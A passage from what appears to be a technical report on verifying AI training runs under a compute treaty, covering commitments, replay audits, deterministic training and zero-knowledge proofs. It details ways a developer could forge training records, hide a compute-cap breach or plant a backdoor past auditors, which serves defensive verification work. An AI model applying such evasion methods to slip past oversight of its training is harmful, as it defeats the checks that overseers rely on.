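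When a training run is spread over several sites, each site records only part of it. Shavit's scheme covers this case as long as every site uses monitored chips, but the sites' records have to be consistent. Each site could keep its own hash chain and commit to every weight update it sends or receives. An update sent from Site 1 should then appear in Site 2's record with the same hash and in the right order. If the sites belong to different companies, the agreement must make one company responsible for the complete transcript. Otherwise, each company could truthfully declare a run below the cap even though the combined run exceeded it.

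### Storing the example run

A full checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter: two for the working copy of the weight, four for a more precise copy, and eight for the optimiser's two running averages. A model with 2×10^11 parameters therefore needs 2.8 terabytes per checkpoint. Saving one every 100 steps over a million steps produces 10,000 checkpoints, which take up 28 petabytes. The training text needs much less space, at 200 terabytes for 5×10^13 tokens of four bytes each. The verifier stores only a 32-byte commitment to each checkpoint, or 320 kilobytes in total.

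If disk space costs $20 a terabyte and a chip costs $2 an hour, the disks would cost $560,000, about 0.7% of the $84 million for computing. Shavit suggests that developers would accept a 1% overhead far more readily than 20%, so even the full record looks affordable for a run of this kind. But the prover would need transcripts for every run on a chip that inspectors might pick, including thousands of small experiments. Without a transcript, nobody can tell whether a fragment of weights came from a small run or a large one.

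Saving less often reduces storage but means each check requires more computation. The table assumes a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips running at the same speed as those in the example.

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Time to re-run one segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 28 petabytes | 4 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.8 petabytes | 42 hours |
| 10,000 | 100 | 280 terabytes | 17 days |

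To save storage, a prover could commit to a checkpoint every 100 steps but keep only every tenth. If the auditor asked for a missing one, the prover would rebuild it from the last one kept, which would take its 20,000 chips less than two hours. This works only if the training program gives exactly the same result every time. Otherwise the rebuilt checkpoint will differ in a few last digits, its hash will be completely different, and an honest prover will appear to have cheated.

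It would be safer to choose the segments as the run proceeds. The prover keeps every checkpoint for a week, about 800 of them or 2.3 petabytes. At the end of the week, when the verifier already has the commitments, the auditor names the segments it wants. The prover keeps the checkpoints at the start and end of each named segment, plus every tenth checkpoint in case of later suspicions, and deletes the rest. With 300 segments chosen over the whole run, the total stays under 7 petabytes, and nothing needs to be rebuilt.

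The prover would normally hold all this data itself, so it could destroy the data, and a hash cannot prevent that. Sending the verifier an encrypted copy would guard against this, but would expose the prover's secrets if anyone ever broke the encryption. The treaty should instead require two copies in separate places and treat missing data as a failed check. Shavit likewise regards a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

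How long to keep each part of the record depends on its purpose. In Shavit's scheme, the prover stores the checkpoints until the verifier has inspected them. After that, keeping a few dozen would probably be enough in case new evidence reopens the question. The code, the operation count and the commitment to the final weights have to be kept much longer if the treaty counts the compute used to train a model's ancestors toward that model's total. The retention period for the data falls somewhere in between. The data may contain personal information that privacy law requires the developer to delete, and the treaty would have to specify which obligation takes priority.

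### Connecting the record to the model in use

The transcript ends with a commitment to the final weights, but the file customers use is rarely identical to the final checkpoint. Developers drop the optimiser's state, round the weights to save memory, and rearrange them for the chips that will run the model. Rounding the example model from two bytes per weight to one turns a 400-gigabyte file into a 200-gigabyte one with a different hash.

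The transcript therefore has to include the conversion as a final step. The conversion involves no training and can be made to give the same result every time, so the auditing software can repeat it and check that the hashes match exactly. Fine-tuning changes what the model has learned, so it needs a new transcript that starts from the old commitment.

The verifier still needs to know whether the data centre is really running the file. Shavit suggests also taking snapshots of chips that serve customers. Since the weights on those chips stay fixed, the prover can commit to the file as a Merkle tree, with one branch for each chip's fragment. The verifier can then check whether a snapshot matches a branch without re-running anything. Without snapshot firmware, the verifier would have to rely on signed statements from the hardware or re-run a sample of the model's answers.

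### Will the commitments still hold in ten years?

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had led researchers to weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, but said that the US government's new "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies said they would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

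The best clues come from an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published three days earlier. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA tells operators to look for the common 256-bit elliptic curves, a mathematical basis for digital signatures and for agreeing on encryption keys, but not for RSA, an older method. He concluded that those curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the same alternatives. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, writes that The New York Times has since reported that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography.

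If elliptic-curve cryptography is broken, the hashes are still safe for now, because SHA-256 and Merkle trees do not use elliptic curves, but the signatures on them may not be. A signature shows who made a commitment. If signatures can be forged, a verifier could fabricate a record in the prover's name, or a prover could disown a genuine record by claiming it was forged. In one version of Shavit's scheme, each chip signs its hashes and sends them to a server that the verifier trusts, so a prover who could forge chip signatures could submit a false history of the training run.

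A signature scheme is harder to replace in hardware than in software. One of the metering designs in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts thousands of small elliptic-curve circuits on each chip, with keys in memory that nobody can change after manufacture. If someone breaks the elliptic-curve cryptography, every chip of that design is compromised.

Old records are best protected if several parties hold the commitments from the start. If the verifier and two neutral states each received the same 32 bytes in March 2027, a signature forged in 2035 will not change their copies. The prover could also publish the commitments, since they reveal nothing. New signatures should use a post-quantum method. Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the main one, ML-DSA, in November 2026, but SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) remarks that the attack would need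 a quantum computer larger than the universe, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remains confident in its standards. Another of those standards, SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions, so it seems the natural choice for a record that already depends on hashes. Its signatures are large, at 8 to 50 kilobytes, but that hardly matters here.

Hash functions can fail too. SHA-1 became a US standard in 1995, and in 2017 researchers in Amsterdam and at Google produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash. A prover who could produce two training records with the same hash could commit to one and later present the other. AI may also shorten the warning before a failure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that a model had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and had found a new attack on a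 reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither result affected systems in use.

The prover can guard against this with little extra work by committing with two unrelated hash functions, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3, so that a forger would have to defeat both. The treaty should also provide for renewing commitments when experts begin to doubt a hash function. The prover would hash the stored files again with a new function, under supervision, and everybody would record the new commitment next to the old one. Reading 28 petabytes from 1,000 disks in parallel would take less than two days. But renewal has to happen before the old function fails, and it only works for files that still exist, so the commitment to a deleted checkpoint can never be stronger than the hash function used to make it.

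## Checking the record by re-running parts of it

Replay is meant to expose a record that was false from the start, which commitments cannot do. The auditing software re-runs a few segments of the training run and compares the results with the record.

### One replay, step by step

For the example run, with its 10,000 segments of 100 steps, an audit would go like this.

1. The prover commits to its code, its data order and its checkpoints.
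2. A random draw selects the segments. The numbers must come from a source that neither side controls, and must not exist until the prover has committed. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, propose a public beacon, a service that publishes a fresh unpredictable number at regular times. They would combine that number with the final hash of the record.
3. The prover copies the code, and each selected segment's starting checkpoint and data, into the trusted cluster. The auditing software hashes the files and compares the results with the commitments.
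4. The trusted cluster trains for 100 steps.
5. The software measures how far the resulting weights are from those in the committed end checkpoint, and reports a pass or a fail.

At each checkpoint, Xia and colleagues save the weights, the optimiser's state, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generators and the place in the data. If any of these is missing, an honestly reported segment can fail the check when it is re-run.

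Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, give a simple formula for the comparison in step 5:

error = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w is the starting weights, w′ the committed end weights and ŵ the end weights from the replay. The double bars mean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each weight. Dividing by the distance the weights moved in the replay makes early segments, when weights change quickly, comparable with late ones. An honest segment scores close to 0. If the prover skipped the segment and recorded the same checkpoint as its start and end, the score is exactly 1.

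The software also has to check that each segment starts where the previous one ended, and that the final segment ends at the weights with commitment W. Without this check, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a prover could submit genuine segments from one run with the model from another. The check needs only hashes, so the software can cover all 10,000 joins between segments.

### False records that replay correctly

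The verifier in Jia and colleagues' proof of learning re-ran the training intervals in which the weights had changed the most. Early schemes of this kind could accept false records, some of which took less computation to produce than actually training the model.

In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud set out a stricter version, proof of training data. Baker and colleagues explain that the record must be faithful, meaning that the declared training really produces the declared weights, and unique, meaning that nobody could in practice have produced the record without doing that training. Replay tests only faithfulness. A prover with weights from a forbidden run could invent an innocent history in which every segment replays correctly, either by choosing starting weights already close to the target or by searching for an order of the data that happens to move the weights toward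 it.

The remedies take these choices away from the prover. Shavit requires the starting weights to come from a public random-number generator, which addresses the first trick. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud also randomize the order of the data, which defeats any forgery that depends on a carefully chosen order.

Two more tests take little enough computation to run on every segment. The first uses the fact that a model predicts text a little better just after training on it. The checkpoint at the end of segment 500 should predict that segment's data unusually well, but not the data in segment 501. This catches a prover who lists data it never used. According to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the test is much worse at catching undeclared data, because a model trained on something extra still predicts the declared data unusually well. The second test looks for abrupt jumps in the weights,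 which could show where a prover had joined two runs together.

A prover can also cheat in the code. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that reads precomputed weights hidden in the data and copies them into the model. A replay would run the same code and get the same result. Their remedy is to require every program to have the form

new weights = old weights + u(gradients so far)

where a gradient is the direction that would reduce the model's errors, and u is a short update rule. They suggest a limit of 10,000 characters for u, which is far too short to contain 200 billion weights. The auditing software can also calculate the gradients with its own code and check that they match.

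Reinforcement learning rules out both committing to the data in advance and using a random data order. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the prover did not generate the answers in a way that makes forgery easier, but nobody has a tested method for doing this. They also warn that all these defences are rules of thumb with limited experimental support, so somebody may find a forgery that gets past all of them.

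### How many segments to replay

If a share s of the segments is false and the auditor picks k at random, the chance of missing every false one is about (1 − s)^k. If 1% of the segments are false and the auditor picks 300, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 5%. It is much higher when the prover falsifies fewer segments.

| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 replays find one | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
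|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 300 |
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Replaying 300 segments takes 3% of the run's computation, or 1.8×10^24 operations. About 580 chips could do this in 90 days, which would cost $2.5 million at $2 per chip per hour. Replaying 2,600 segments would take about a quarter of the run's computation.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on small networks by fabricating part of a run and replaying ten segments of it. With 10% of the run fabricated, the formula's upper limit on the share of cheats that pass is 35%, and the measured share was between 31% and 49%, depending on the type of network. With 30% fabricated, the limit is 3%, and the measured share was 2–4%. The 49% was mostly due to chance in which segments were picked, since 21 of the 22 cheats that passed for that network had no fabricated segment among the ten.

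A prover might need to falsify only one segment to hide that it broke the compute cap. Suppose it trained for 1.67 million steps and used 10^26 FLOP. It could leave 670,000 consecutive steps out of the record and present the checkpoints on either side of the gap as the start and end of one ordinary segment. All the other segments would be genuine, and 300 replays would have a 3% chance of finding the false one.

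The test for jumps is therefore essential to a compute cap. The hidden steps would normally move the weights much further than the 100 steps in an ordinary segment, so the false segment would stand out. The prover's best response is to spread the gap over many segments, which makes random replay effective again. Suppose the software flags any segment that moves the weights more than ten times as far as its neighbours do. If distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, each false segment can hide about 900 steps, and the prover needs about 740 false segments. The 300 replays would almost certainly find one. However, training doesn't move the weights in a straight line, so distance may grow more slowly. If it grows with the square root of the number of steps, the prover needs only 67 false segments, and the chance of detection falls to 87%.

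Breaking a compute cap is relatively easy to detect this way because the violation is so large. But a prover who wants to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) may need to tamper with only a few steps, and does not need to change the weights much.

Drawing segments weekly saves storage. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the auditor draws a fixed quota as training proceeds, the prover knows that nobody will check the rest of the run once the quota is used up. The auditor should instead give every segment an independent 3% chance of selection. The number selected would then vary a little around 300, but cheating would be as risky in the last week as in the first.

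### Looking for suspicious segments

One option is to replay the segments that look odd. Xia and colleagues tried this on fine-tuning jobs that a customer pays an outside provider to run. They ranked steps by how sharply the model's error changed and how far the weights moved, then used 80% of the checks on the top 15% of steps.

The benefit depended on how the provider cheated. The top group included 9 of 15 false steps when the provider quadrupled the learning rate, but only 1 of 15 when it skipped updates. In trials on a smaller model, the targeted audit took less time than a random one with the same chance of hitting a false step for two versions of the learning-rate cheat (49% less for one and 67% less for the other), but 38% more time for skipped updates. Setting the number of checks in each audit also required knowing which steps were false, which a real auditor would not know.

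The prover reports these measurements, so it can smooth them. Replay exposes a false report only if the auditor chooses that step. A treaty could use such rankings to add a few checks, but shouldn't use them to reduce the number chosen at random.

Nguyen and colleagues asked whether statistics could replace replay. Their verifier trains a reference model and compares at least 14 statistics per step with those from the run being audited. This can catch crude tampering with the gradients, but only replay caught forgeries made by copying genuine statistics and adding a little noise. The best statistical detector rated a fabricated run of this kind as more suspicious than an honest one just 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

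Because of the reference model, the method also takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again. For the example run, that would be between 9×10^25 and 1.4×10^26 FLOP, so the audit itself might break the treaty. In the tests, the replays alone took less than 1.5 seconds per run, while training took 6 to 25 seconds.

### A fingerprint at every step

Liu and Sharma designed their system to help scientists trust each other's results, and it comes with a public leaderboard for verified runs. It records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step, rather than saving a checkpoint every 100 steps, so it can check individual steps. It re-runs about one step in a hundred immediately, while the necessary data is still in the computer's memory.

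A recording program runs alongside the training program. Before each step, it fingerprints the weights, the optimiser's state and the batch of data. After the step, it fingerprints the new weights and state. It then calculates a random-looking number between 0 and 1 from a hash of the record so far, and re-runs the step if the number is below 0.01. The record already includes the fingerprints of the step's result, so the prover must commit to that result before it can tell whether the program will re-run the step.

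To re-run a step, the program subtracts the update from the new weights to recover the old ones, fetches a saved copy of the optimiser's state and runs a sealed copy of the training code. It compares the fingerprint of the weights, the whole optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. Finally, it signs each entry with a new key and adds it to a hash chain.

The fingerprint of the weights, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch, has to be quick to compute. The program multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns, then hashes the result. A row of 1,000 weights might become 10 numbers, each a different weighted sum of the whole row. A prover that wants to change the row without changing those sums has to satisfy 10 equations. If it alters 10 weights or fewer, the only solution is to change nothing, so it must alter at least 11. This makes a random check of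 a single weight more likely to find a difference.

Checking single steps makes it harder to hide a violation by packing it into a few segments. Suppose a prover trains on undeclared data for 300 steps of the example run. If it packs them into three segments, replaying 300 segments has only a 9% chance of finding one of the three. Checking 1% of individual steps has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 300, wherever they are, and repeats a third as much training. But if the prover replaces the weights in a single step, this check has only a 1% chance of finding it, so the test for jumps is still necessary.

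### How strong is the guarantee?

Liu and Sharma prove that the probability of accepting a record with at least k false steps is at most ε^k, where ε is the largest chance of missing one false step. When a false step changes the optimiser's state, ε is 0.99. Training on undeclared data normally changes that state, because different data gives different gradients. A record with 300 such steps would have at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

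The guarantee is much weaker if the prover edits the weights directly and leaves the optimiser's state correct. If the edit is designed to preserve the sketch, only the random check of one weight is guaranteed any chance of detecting it. The proof is correct, but for an edit to 11 of a model's 2 billion weights, it guarantees a detection probability of only about 1 in 18 billion per false step.

The evidence that the sketch is secure against direct edits therefore comes from experiments. Liu and Sharma took a model with 100 million parameters and used optimisation to look for edits that would change its behaviour on chosen text while preserving the sketch. The sketch still detected every edit shown in their plots. The harder they tried to preserve the sketch, the less they could change the model's behaviour on the chosen text without also damaging it on ordinary text. These results are encouraging,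 but the test used passages of only 64 tokens, and a state could put far more effort into the attack.

The proof also depends on several assumptions:

- Nobody can break the hash functions or the signatures.
- The prover gets one attempt per registered run, and an abandoned attempt counts as a failure. Otherwise it could start again until the random checks missed its false steps.
- The weights at the end of one step really are the weights at the start of the next, and a trusted recording program enforces this.
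- Arithmetic is exact, which it isn't on real chips.

The trusted program is the biggest obstacle for a treaty. In the fast version, it runs on the prover's own machine and is protected by code that is deliberately hard to understand. Liu and Sharma assume that the prover cannot copy the program's secrets or imitate it. That may be reasonable for a scientific leaderboard, but an intelligence agency could spend months reverse-engineering the program. Hiding the code also means that the two sides cannot both read the auditing software. Liu and Sharma's proof assumes a slower alternative, in which the program produces a cryptographic proof of its own execution.

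In the experiments, Liu and Sharma secretly swapped, added or removed training sequences. When they changed as many sequences as earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, checking 1% of steps detected the change almost every time. The detection rates closely matched the theory.

The tests used models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On two H100 chips, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. For the example run, 19% more time would add 16 days and about $16 million. The actual increase could be larger, because the system does much of its extra copying while chips wait for data from each other, and developers of large runs try to eliminate such waiting.

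### What the checker gets to see

These systems were mostly built for customers and scientists, who can often tolerate more disclosure than rival states can. Xia and colleagues let the auditor inspect the model, checkpoints and data, and Nguyen and colleagues give the verifier the dataset and sampled checkpoints. Liu and Sharma keep the training method private, but their record includes a searchable fingerprint of every short passage in the training data. Their website uses these fingerprints to identify known texts, so a rival could use them to find out which public documents a developer had trained on.

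*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, the system that comes closest to what a treaty needs. It lets a customer check the fine-tuning of a model whose weights the provider keeps secret. The replay runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's owner, and the customer receives only the result.

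The protected area in AFTUNE's tests had 16 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold a whole large model. AFTUNE therefore divides training into blocks by layer as well as by step. A block might cover four layers for eight steps. The provider records the numbers that enter and leave each block, and the protected processor recomputes the calculations inside it. The processor can check any block without loading the rest of the model. On models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, recording added 11–36% to training time, and checking one block took between 21 seconds and two minutes.

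Scaling this up would be difficult. The example model has 100 layers, each 13,000 numbers wide. Dividing it into blocks of four layers gives 26 boundaries, and at each one the provider stores two sets of 13,000 numbers per token, at two bytes per number. That is 1.35 megabytes per token, or 68 exabytes for the run. The disks would cost about $1.4 billion, compared with $84 million for the computing. The provider could instead recompute these numbers when the auditor asks, but only if the recomputation gave exactly the same result.

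An ordinary processor would also be far too slow. At 10^13 operations a second, it would need about 17 hours to repeat one layer of one training step. Checks under a treaty would need protected AI chips or a trusted cluster.

| System | Largest model tested | Cost of recording | Cost of checking | What the checker sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion parameters, pre-training | Up to 19% more time, including re-runs | Reading the record | Fingerprints of weights and text |
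| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 parameters | Storing up to one pass through the data | 1.5–2.3 times retraining | Dataset, statistics and sampled checkpoints |
| Xia and colleagues | 7 billion for a full audit, 14 billion for replay alone | 13–50% more time at 7 billion | 40% of training time in one audit | Model, data and checkpoints |
| Jin and colleagues | 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning | 11–36% more time at 8 and 14 billion | 21–122 seconds per block | The result |

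The percentages are not directly comparable, because the models, tasks and chips differed.

### Why honest replays disagree

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. An AI chip splits each large sum among thousands of small processors, and the order in which it combines their results can vary between runs. Different chip models and software versions may also divide the work differently.

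Differences between a training run and its replay become large over a whole run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes training a one-billion-parameter model twice from the same random seed on the same type of hardware. The prompts that defeated each model's safety training overlapped only slightly more than they did for models trained from different seeds. Replay works on short segments because the differences have had little time to grow.

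The simplest solution is to accept a small mismatch, but it is hard to decide how small. Nguyen and colleagues had the verifier replay segments of its own honest run and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error. For an image-recognition network, this gave tolerances between 0.05 and 0.84, on a scale where skipping the segment scores 1. In one case, the prover had trained for only 35 of a segment's 50 steps, but the segment passed because its error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65. Even so, some honest runs of the same type of network exceeded the tolerance and were rejected.

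Errors can add up even when the tolerance is tight. Suppose the auditor accepts errors of up to 1% of a segment's weight change, and the prover pushes the weights by just under that amount in the same direction in every segment. After 10,000 segments, the prover has moved the weights about as far as 100 segments of training would, without failing any check. Ordinary rounding errors point in many directions and mostly cancel out. Auditing software could therefore check the size of each mismatch and also average the mismatches from all 300 replays to look for a consistent direction.

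Jin and colleagues offer some evidence that tolerances can be safe. They looked for the smallest change to a model's weights that would plant a backdoor or make it give a chosen wrong answer. The changes had to be orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors in replayed training. But the attack made the whole change at once, so small changes repeated over thousands of segments might still work. Tolerances were unsafe for checking a finished model's answers with 16-bit numbers, because some successful attacks were no larger than the rounding errors. Switching to 32-bit numbers solved that problem.

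### Making replays exact

If a replay always gave exactly the same result, the auditor could compare hashes, and there would be no tolerance to exploit. Xia and colleagues achieved this by using the same type of chip and the same software for training and replay, restoring the full state from each checkpoint, and selecting routines that always add numbers in the same order. They replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched.

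The fixed order makes training slower. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the complete system added 13% to training time with sequences of 512 tokens, 26% with 1,024 and 50% with 2,048. Pre-training usually uses sequences longer than 2,048 tokens. Nearly all of the added time came from the fixed-order routines, and hashing and saving the record added less than 1%. The prover has to train this way for the whole run, because it does not know which segments the auditor will choose. For the example run, a 13–50% increase would add $11 million to $42 million, much more than the replays would cost.

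Whole-number arithmetic would avoid rounding differences on any chip, but Xia and colleagues found that the numbers inside language models vary too widely in size for the format they tried. Other researchers, including Srivastava and colleagues in 2024, have looked for ways to keep ordinary arithmetic and control the rounding. Verde, a 2025 system, uses operations designed to give identical results on different hardware. OPEN-1B (2026) applies deterministic execution to a training run described in its title as fully auditable.

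These projects use exact reproduction to settle disputes with little computation. Suppose the prover and an auditor both run the same training and end up with different weights. They compare the hashes of their checkpoints from halfway through. If the hashes match, the disagreement began in the second half, and otherwise it began in the first. They then split that half in the same way. About 20 rounds are enough to find the first disputed step among a million, and a referee needs to re-run only that step. The drawback for a treaty is that somebody must first repeat the whole run, or at least a whole segment, to find out whether there is a dispute.

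Hawkeye (2026) reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia's AI chips exactly on an ordinary processor. If the two sides distrust each other's AI chips, a referee could therefore use a simpler machine that both accept. The machine would be too slow to repeat a whole segment, but the referee could use it to check which side had done a particular multiplication correctly.

Exact replay would suit a treaty better than replay within a tolerance, because the parties would not have to negotiate how much error to allow. It may also be the only way to catch a small manipulation spread over thousands of segments. Exact replay is slow at present, so faster routines that add numbers in a fixed order are probably the most valuable contribution engineers could make to this part of the audit.

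### From two chips to 20,000

The four prototypes were tested on much smaller runs than the example run, which has 100 times as many parameters as the biggest model in Liu and Sharma's tests and uses 10,000 times as many chips. Their timing measurements covered 100 million tokens, which the example run processes in two steps. The exact replays by Xia and colleagues came from fine-tuning runs of at most 300 steps using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

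A bigger trusted cluster would not close this gap, because the cluster has to imitate a much larger machine. In the example, 1,000 chips have to repeat what 20,000 did. Each chip would do the work of 20 in turn, and the cluster would then have to combine the results in the original order. Recording and following that order is possible in principle, but it would require changes to the communication software that developers tune most carefully for speed. None of the four projects tried it.

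In large runs, a faulty chip may also occasionally miscalculate without crashing, and an exact comparison would treat the result as a false segment. If this happened in one segment in 10,000, an audit of 300 segments would have about a 3% chance of accusing an honest prover. Replaying the segment again would not help, because the error is in the original record. The parties would need a rule for handling isolated mismatches without giving cheats an excuse.

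None of the four teams tested reinforcement learning either. An auditor would have to repeat the weight updates and also check that the saved answers came from the model. Checking the answers should take less computation than generating them again, because the auditor can feed a saved answer through the model in one pass and use the recorded random seeds to check each word. But small rounding differences can change which word the model picks, so this check also needs exact arithmetic or another tolerance.

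The biggest unknown is how well these checks would withstand a capable opponent. Nguyen and colleagues tested only one way of fabricating a run and did not test a forger who adapted to the replay check, while Xia and colleagues planted errors at fixed positions. A more convincing trial would use a real pre-training run on at least a few thousand chips. One team would get several months and a large computing budget to produce a false record, and another would have to find the false segments using only the trusted cluster and the agreed software.

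## Proving facts about training with zero-knowledge proofs

A replay requires loading the prover's weights and data into a machine that both sides trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, the weights and data could stay on the prover's own computers. The prover would send the verifier a short file that shows a claim about the run to be true and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers worked out how to do this in principle in the 1980s, but doing it for the training of a large model still takes far too much computation.

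### What a proof guarantees

Every proof concerns an exact statement, such as "the weights behind commitment W, run on these 512 tokens, predict them with an average error of 2.1". The commitment, tokens and error are public, while the weights and all intermediate results are secret.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties a proof system needs. An honest prover can always convince the verifier (completeness). A dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted (soundness). The verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing more (zero knowledge). Checking the proof takes much less work than running the computation it describes (succinctness).

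Cryptographers establish that a proof is zero-knowledge by showing that someone without the secret could produce a fake that no practical test could tell from the real one. The real proof therefore cannot contain anything useful about the secret, and nobody has to list everything it might reveal. The possibility of faking a proof this way doesn't help anyone cheat, because the faker is allowed to choose the verifier's random questions in advance, which a real prover cannot do.

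### Turning a training step into equations

Take a model with a single weight, w = 3, that predicts y by multiplying w by x. It trains on one example, x = 2 and y = 10, with a learning rate of 1/8. The step consists of four equations:

- prediction: p = w × x, or 6 = 3 × 2
- error: e = p − y, or −4 = 6 − 10
- gradient: g = e × x, or −8 = −4 × 2
- update: 8 × (w − w′) = g, which gives a new weight w′ = 4

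The prover commits to all these numbers and proves that they satisfy the equations. The verifier sees the equations and the commitments, but none of the numbers.

A step of the example run takes 6×10^19 operations, so checking them one at a time would take as long as training. But most of them are part of matrix multiplications, which are much easier to check than to do. To check that C = A × B, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers r, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare the answer with C times r. For matrices 13,000 numbers wide, this takes about 500 million multiplications instead of 2.2 trillion, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail the check.

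The verifier of a secret model cannot see A, B or C, so proof systems use a more elaborate version of this trick, the sumcheck protocol. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The prover encodes each matrix as a polynomial, an expression like 3x² + 2x + 7, and commits to it. Two different polynomials of degree 2 can agree for at most two values of x, so if two such polynomials match at a point chosen at random from an enormous range, they are almost certainly the same. Over a series of short rounds, the protocol reduces the claim about the whole multiplication to a claim about one random point. For matrices 13,000 wide, this version takes 42 rounds. The prover then reveals a masked form of the value at that point and shows that it fits the commitment. In practice, a hash of the messages so far supplies the random choices, so the proof is a single file that anyone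 can check later.

Two features of neural networks make this method harder to apply. First, networks use fractional numbers, but the equations use whole numbers, so the prover has to convert every fractional number to a whole number of small units and prove that it rounded correctly. Second, networks use functions such as exponentials and square roots, which are not simple sums and products, so the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

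The last task is to connect the proofs of individual training steps. The proof of step 2 also shows that step 1 has a valid proof and ended with the weights from which step 2 began. Repeating this for each later step produces one proof of the whole run, which is no larger at the end than near the start.

### What researchers have proved about training

In 2023, Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first practical protocols, which covered logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Liang and colleagues re-ran that system on a model with about 1,000 parameters. Committing to the data took an hour, generating the proof took another ten minutes, and the resulting file was 350 megabytes.

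Later systems produced proofs for neural networks. *zkDL* (2023), by Haochen Sun and colleagues, proves an update to an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters in under a second, using 64 training examples at a time. That is fast for a proof, but Liu and Sharma cite this figure as evidence that such methods are usually too slow. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters and examples, counting each token as an example, proving one step of the example run could take about 500 years on the same hardware. Another system, Kaizen (2024), took about 15 minutes to prove each step for an image-recognition network similar in size to zkDL's.

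Fine-tuning with LoRA is easier to prove because only a small set of added weights changes. Liao and colleagues, using a system later renamed VeriLoRA, proved that the predictions, gradients and updates were computed correctly for LoRA training on models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that folds the training steps together to prove that a released model came from a public starting model, a declared training program and a committed dataset. The proof can also enforce quotas on where the data came from and hide which examples went into which batch. A treaty that limited certain kinds of data would need both. Proving takes time, and the proof-friendly arithmetic made the model slightly worse, raising perplexity by 2–3%.

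Proofs of this kind cover only the parts of training that have been written as equations, as Xia and colleagues point out. If nobody wrote an equation for the optimiser's running averages, for instance, the prover could set them to any values and still produce a valid proof.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving a fact about the finished model instead. The auditor chooses a measure, the prover commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the test text. The prover proves the committed model's score on that text. This takes one pass through the model, however long training lasted.

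| System | What it proves | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Training of a model with 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes | 350 MB | 30 seconds |
| Kaizen | Training of a 10-million-parameter image network | 15 minutes per step | 1.6 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning on 2,048 tokens at a time | 17–31 seconds per step | 4–6 MB | Under 0.2 seconds |
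| Liang and colleagues | Test score of a finished model with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 seconds | 18–21 MB | Under 0.5 seconds |

The last row is an estimate. Liang and colleagues timed the parts of the calculation separately on artificial inputs and added up the times, which gave 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters.

A treaty could use this method to enforce a limit on perplexity or to run scheduled safety tests without revealing the weights. But the prover sees the test text once the auditor has chosen it, so each test works only once, and the method is unsuitable for tests that are dangerous to disclose.

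Another weakness of the method is that its commitments depend on an elliptic curve. If the flaws announced in December 2026 extend to this curve, a prover could commit to one model and prove things about another.

### FlashProve

The largest model in any of these proofs was used with FlashProve, which proves facts about running a model rather than training it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve in November as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. Researchers at Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released the code.

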